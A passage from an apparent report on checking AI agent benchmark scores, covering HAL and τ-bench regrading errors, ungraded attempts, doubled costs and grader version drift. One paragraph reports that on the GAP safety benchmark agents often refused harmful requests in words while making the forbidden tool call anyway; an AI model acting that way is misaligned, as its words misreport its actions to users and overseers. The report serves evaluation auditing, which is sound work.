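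Another option is to let an independent organisation run the closed setup on private tasks. ARC Prize already tests open submissions on private tasks. It audits the code, runs it on the Semi-Private games, and accepts a score on ARC-AGI-3 only if it is within 15 points of the score on the public games. This check is good at catching a scaffold that works only on games its developer has seen, but a scaffold tuned less heavily to those games could pass. An auditor could run the same check on a closed agent without publishing its code.

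Withholding a setup is easiest to defend when publishing it could cause harm. OpenAI tested Astra without its usual safeguards to see whether it could turn known software flaws into working attacks. A scaffold that makes a model better at this would be useful to criminals, and publishing it could do more harm than leaving the score harder to reproduce. The evaluator can still publish the score under an ordinary open scaffold, the number of setups tried, and a general description of the best one. It can also give the code to a government institute or another trusted reviewer. Private tasks are worth protecting too, but that justifies withholding the tasks and their trajectories, not the scaffold.

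Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding a scaffold. A company may not want competitors to copy an agent that took years to build, and it has no duty to publish the code, but it chose to advertise the score. Buyers can test the product themselves if the company presents the score as a result for the product. But if the company puts the score in a table that ranks models, it should add the model's score under an open scaffold, because readers have no other way to separate the model's performance from the secret scaffold's contribution.

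## Checking a published score from its code and logs

Each of GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than $17,000, so few readers can afford to repeat one. But if an evaluator publishes its code and trajectories, a reader can check much of a result in a few days at almost no cost. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) did this for the HAL and τ²-bench leaderboards without running an agent or calling a model. It found four errors, one of which accounts for all of a 13-point gap between two scaffolds.

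### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the cheap checks, since the later ones depend on them.

1. Identify the full setup. List the settings that a second laboratory would need, and mark those that the evaluator left out.
2. Confirm the number of tasks scored. Find out how many attempts the evaluator started, how many finished, and how many the grader judged.
3. Recompute the score from the stored trajectories, first by adding up the stored grades and then, if possible, by running the grader again.
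4. Read a sample of successes and a separate sample of failures.
5. Recompute the cost from the logged model calls.
6. Compare the grader's version with the version behind any other score in the comparison.

Checking starts with the setup because a log is hard to interpret without it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives an example from Cybench, a set of security exercises. Before interpreting the logs, the team noted which tools the agents had and that the agents had not been explicitly told they were being evaluated.

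In HAL's case, this step shows that the two scaffolds differed in more than generality. HAL ran TAU-bench's airline tasks under Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark, and under its own general scaffold. Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the system prompt, while an agent in the general scaffold has to open a file to read it, and the step limits also differed. Even a correctly measured gap between the two scores would therefore not show how much generality alone lowers the score.

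### Attempts that the grader never judged

An attempt can end without a result because a container crashes, a model service returns an error, or the agent submits nothing. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for testing or training agents. None reports the number of failed, crashed or skipped attempts beside the score. In 31, the code drops such attempts without a visible count, and in 11 it treats them as ordinary failures.

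Whether tasks with no submitted patch count as failures can affect a comparison between scaffolds. GPT-4o scored 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified with Agentless and 23.2% with SWE-agent. Agentless submitted no patch for 4 of the 500 tasks, and SWE-agent submitted none for 50. If we count only submitted patches, the scores become 194/496 = 39.1% and 116/450 = 25.8%, and the gap shrinks from 15.6 points to 13.3. Counting a missing patch as a failure is usually better, since a customer who gets no patch still has the bug, but both scores must use the same rule.

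HAL stored a grade for every attempt, but some of those grades did not come from the grader. TAU-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends. The agent can end it by calling certain tools, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, and the simulated customer can end it by replying with a stop signal.

The general scaffold instead runs its own loop until the agent has finished, sends the customer one closing message, and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the stop signal, so the conversation never formally ends, the grader doesn't run, and HAL's software records a score of zero. The grader ran on 98% of attempts under Tool-Calling but only 51% under the general scaffold.

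Liu recommends printing this share, the graded fraction, beside every score. A reader who saw "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would know not to compare that score with one marked "graded 98%".

### Running the grader again

Adding up HAL's stored grades reproduces its published scores, including the false zeros, so Liu reran the grader on the agents' actions. Liu installed the version of TAU-bench that HAL used, extracted the agents' tool calls from the logged model outputs, and replayed them in the benchmark's environment with the simulated customer switched off. The benchmark's code then compared the final database with the correct one and checked whether the agents had given the customer any required information.

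Liu restricted the comparison to the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. On these tasks, grading every attempt raised the general scaffold's accuracy across ten models from 0.30 to 0.43. For the nine models that also ran under Tool-Calling, the gap between the scaffolds fell from 13 points to zero.

| Model | Tool-Calling, regraded | General scaffold, published | General scaffold, all graded |
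|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The general scaffold still trails for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, but leads by about ten for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two scaffolds therefore tie only on average. The tie removes the evidence that using a general scaffold lowers scores by 13 points on this benchmark, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good for any particular model. The error doesn't affect the wins that Kapoor and colleagues count for specialist scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench Verified Mini, because those benchmarks use other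 graders.

Much of the improvement comes from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the airline's policy forbids. In the reference solution, the agent looks up the booking and refuses, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one, and an agent that did nothing would also match it.

The general scaffold gains roughly 80 passes in 613 attempts, but only 23 of them are on tasks that require a change to the database. In all 23, the agent had made the required change itself, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures. Counting them as passes raises accuracy on tasks of this kind from 0.28 to 0.33. The other passes are weaker evidence of ability, but they belong in the comparison because Tool-Calling had already received passes under the same rule.

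Anyone who regrades trajectories should first test the method on attempts with known grades. Liu's replay reproduced the recorded grade for 97% of the graded attempts under Tool-Calling and 84% under the general scaffold. Nearly all the mismatches under the general scaffold were attempts that had passed originally but failed on replay. The corrected figure of 0.43 is therefore more likely too low than too high.

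### Actions that the agent never took

HAL's stored list of actions contained the grader's actions as well as the agent's, so Liu could not simply replay it. TAU-bench works out the correct final database by resetting the data and carrying out the reference solution in the agent's environment. That environment adds every action to one list, which HAL saves as the agent's. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record contained the complete reference solution.

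The extra actions are usually, but not always, at the end of each list, so deleting the end does not reliably remove them. When the general scaffold transferred a customer to a human, the grader ran before the scaffold added its closing message, which left the grader's actions in the middle. In the first audit, Liu looked for them only at the end and missed 73 attempts, an error Liu corrected in November. A safer method is to compare the stored list with the tool calls in the model's raw output. Liu also proposes that evaluation harnesses label each action with its source (agent, simulated user or grader).

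*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends that logs include what the grader received, the criteria it applied and its decision. A reader can then tell a wrong answer from a missing grade.

### Reading successes and failures

Reading even a small sample of failed attempts would probably have exposed HAL's missing grades. About half of the general scaffold's attempts were ungraded and about 70% counted as failures, so roughly seven in ten failures were ungraded. A random sample of five failures would have about a 0.2% chance of including none of these. The reader would still have to notice that the log ends with a polite message to the customer and no grading step.

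Checking a sample of successes can reveal other problems, such as whether the agent copied an answer or did something harmful along the way. Masters and colleagues give an example from GAP, a safety benchmark that measures whether an agent's written reply refuses a harmful request. Of 4,855 replies labelled safe, 1,002 came with a forbidden tool call. In nearly all of these, the agent refused in words and made the call anyway. Masters and colleagues could discover this without running any model because the published file labelled both the text and the tool calls.

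How much of the logs to read depends on the purpose. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a search for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, should be broad, because someone can check the few hits by hand. Estimating how often the grader is wrong requires a random sample, since a search for suspicious cases would exaggerate the rate.

### Recomputing the cost

HAL logs model calls with a tracing library. Some scaffolds call the model through a wrapper around the provider's software, and the library then records one reply as two nested calls with the same token count. HAL counted both, so it reported exactly twice the correct token use in 70 of the 134 runs with logs. It reported the correct amount in 46. HAL's team had removed duplicate calls when preparing transcripts for its own log analysis, but not when calculating costs.

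HAL's leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* lists a cost of $149.98 for one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort. Liu's corrected figure is $74.99. The run solved 26 of the 50 tasks, so the correction lowers the cost per solved task from $5.77 to $2.88. Both prices look plausible, so a reader could not have noticed the error from the table.

Only some costs were doubled, depending on the scaffold and the model's provider, and this changed which agents looked cheap. Kapoor and colleagues found that the general scaffold was cheaper than the specialist in 20 of 24 comparisons, but that result is uncertain until someone recalculates the costs.

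A reader can check a total by adding up only the outermost calls, or by counting each reply's identifier once, and comparing the result with the reported figure. A ratio of exactly two suggests double counting, but it can also come from how cached text is counted. Masters and colleagues describe two conventions whose totals differ by a factor of two for the same call to an Anthropic model. HAL's costs also ignore discounts for cached text, so even correctly added totals may exceed the bill.

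### Comparing grader versions

Benchmark maintainers sometimes correct the grader while old scores remain on the leaderboard. τ²-bench lets users regrade saved trajectories with newer code, which should make old and new results comparable. Liu tested regrading with four versions of the grader and found three kinds of problems.

The maintainers announced the first change, to the banking tasks, and published scores from before and after it, so readers could see its effect. The change reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise rankings among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

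An earlier release changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the changes but included no warning that scores from before and after were not comparable. When Liu regraded four older files, 77 of 800 attempts changed result, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. The models' scores shifted by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

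In the telecom tasks, the regrading command gave wrong scores for four files. Some trajectories come from a "solo" mode, in which the agent also operates the customer's tools. The command detects this mode by checking for one agent's name, but the four files came from a closely related agent with a different name. The command therefore rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. It printed warnings about individual calls but no error, and still gave a final score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17.

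A reader who regrades a file should start with the version that produced the published score and check that it gives the same score again. The reader should switch to the new version only after the scores match, and then list the tasks whose results change. Liu proposes that the command stop with an error when too many replayed calls return different results from the original calls.

Terminal-Bench (2026) also published a comparison of agents' scores before and after it fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1. Most of the agents it tested improved, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. A reader who compared that agent's new score with another agent's old one could credit the agent for a gain that came from the task fixes.

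Graders can also disagree because they define success differently. Masters and colleagues scored the same τ-bench trajectories twice, once by the final database and once by the agent's tool calls. The choice changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Similar changes moved scores on HumanEval and GPQA, which don't need an agent, by no more than a point, so checking how the grader defines success matters most for agent benchmarks.

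### The maintainers' response and the limits of the audit

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three on its own archive. According to leaderboard notes dated 5 October, some costs include the same reply twice, and the general scaffold's airline scores are a lower bound, not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. The notes also include an instruction to users to remove the reference actions from the trajectories.

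The response was fast and open, but the published numbers and the archive are unchanged. Someone who downloaded the trajectories earlier won't see the notes, so Liu suggests putting a file of known errors inside the dataset. Other researchers may also have used the false zeros. Hardy and colleagues, for example, estimated the reliability of rankings from HAL's attempts, so their TAU-bench estimates may need recalculating. By 3 November, the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and an outside contributor's fix for the telecom problem was still waiting for approval.

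Liu worked alone, so HAL's confirmation of the three HAL errors is valuable. The confirmation does not cover the τ²-bench results, although Liu published the code for both. HAL ran each model only once or twice under each scaffold, with about 41 relevant tasks per run. At an accuracy of 0.40, the standard error of one run is 7.7 points, so most of the remaining gaps in the table could be due to chance.

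Regrading also can't correct a bad grading rule. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* says that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading or instructions. The general scaffold should have received an accuracy of 0.43 under TAU-bench's rule, but even this corrected figure may be a poor estimate of how well it serves customers.

Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are, and nobody has yet counted them more widely. Liu reasonably expects more elsewhere, because many benchmarks grade at the end of a conversation and many evaluation harnesses log calls through several layers.

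HAL's openness did not prevent any of these errors. Its team had searched this benchmark's logs and found the leak in the few-shot scaffold it withdrew, but it missed the ungraded attempts. The leaderboard marked every airline row as reproduced by the HAL team, but running the same code again would have reproduced the same fault. Still, Liu could find the errors only because HAL had published its code and trajectories, and a closed leaderboard with the same faults would probably still have them.

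### When only part of the record is public

| Check | Only the code is public | Only the logs are public | Only the score is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Prompts and defaults, but not the settings used | Prompts, tools and any recorded settings | Whatever the evaluator states |
| Tasks scored | How the code treats failed attempts | A count of finished and graded attempts | Whether the percentage fits the stated number of tasks |
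| Score | Not possible | Adding up the stored grades | Not possible |
| Successes and failures | Not possible | Possible | Not possible |
| Cost | How the code adds up calls | Possible if the logs include token counts | A rough comparison with similar runs |
| Grader version | Changes between releases | Possible if the logs name the version | The date of the score against the release notes |

A reader who has only the code can still test the path from the scaffold to the grader. The reader replaces the model with a short script that carries out the reference solution to one task, and has the simulated customer give an ordinary reply at the end. The grader should pass this attempt. Under HAL's general scaffold, it would probably have returned a zero, which would have exposed the fault before anyone paid for a full run. The test can't show how often the fault occurred in the published results.

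Logs alone are usually more useful than code alone for judging a particular score, because they record what happened. If the benchmark is public, a reader may be able to run its grader on the logged actions, even if the scaffold is secret. But if the logs contain only final answers, the reader can't tell how the agent reached them or whether it ran out of time.

A reader who has only a score can check little beyond its arithmetic. One run of 50 tasks can produce only even percentages, so a published 51% would mean that the evaluator averaged several runs, gave partial credit or left out some tasks. All 26 accuracies on HAL's airline page pass this check, even though the grader never judged about half of the general scaffold's attempts. The most useful record to request is a list of results for each task, with a column showing whether the grader ran. An evaluator can provide this without revealing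 the scaffold or the tasks.
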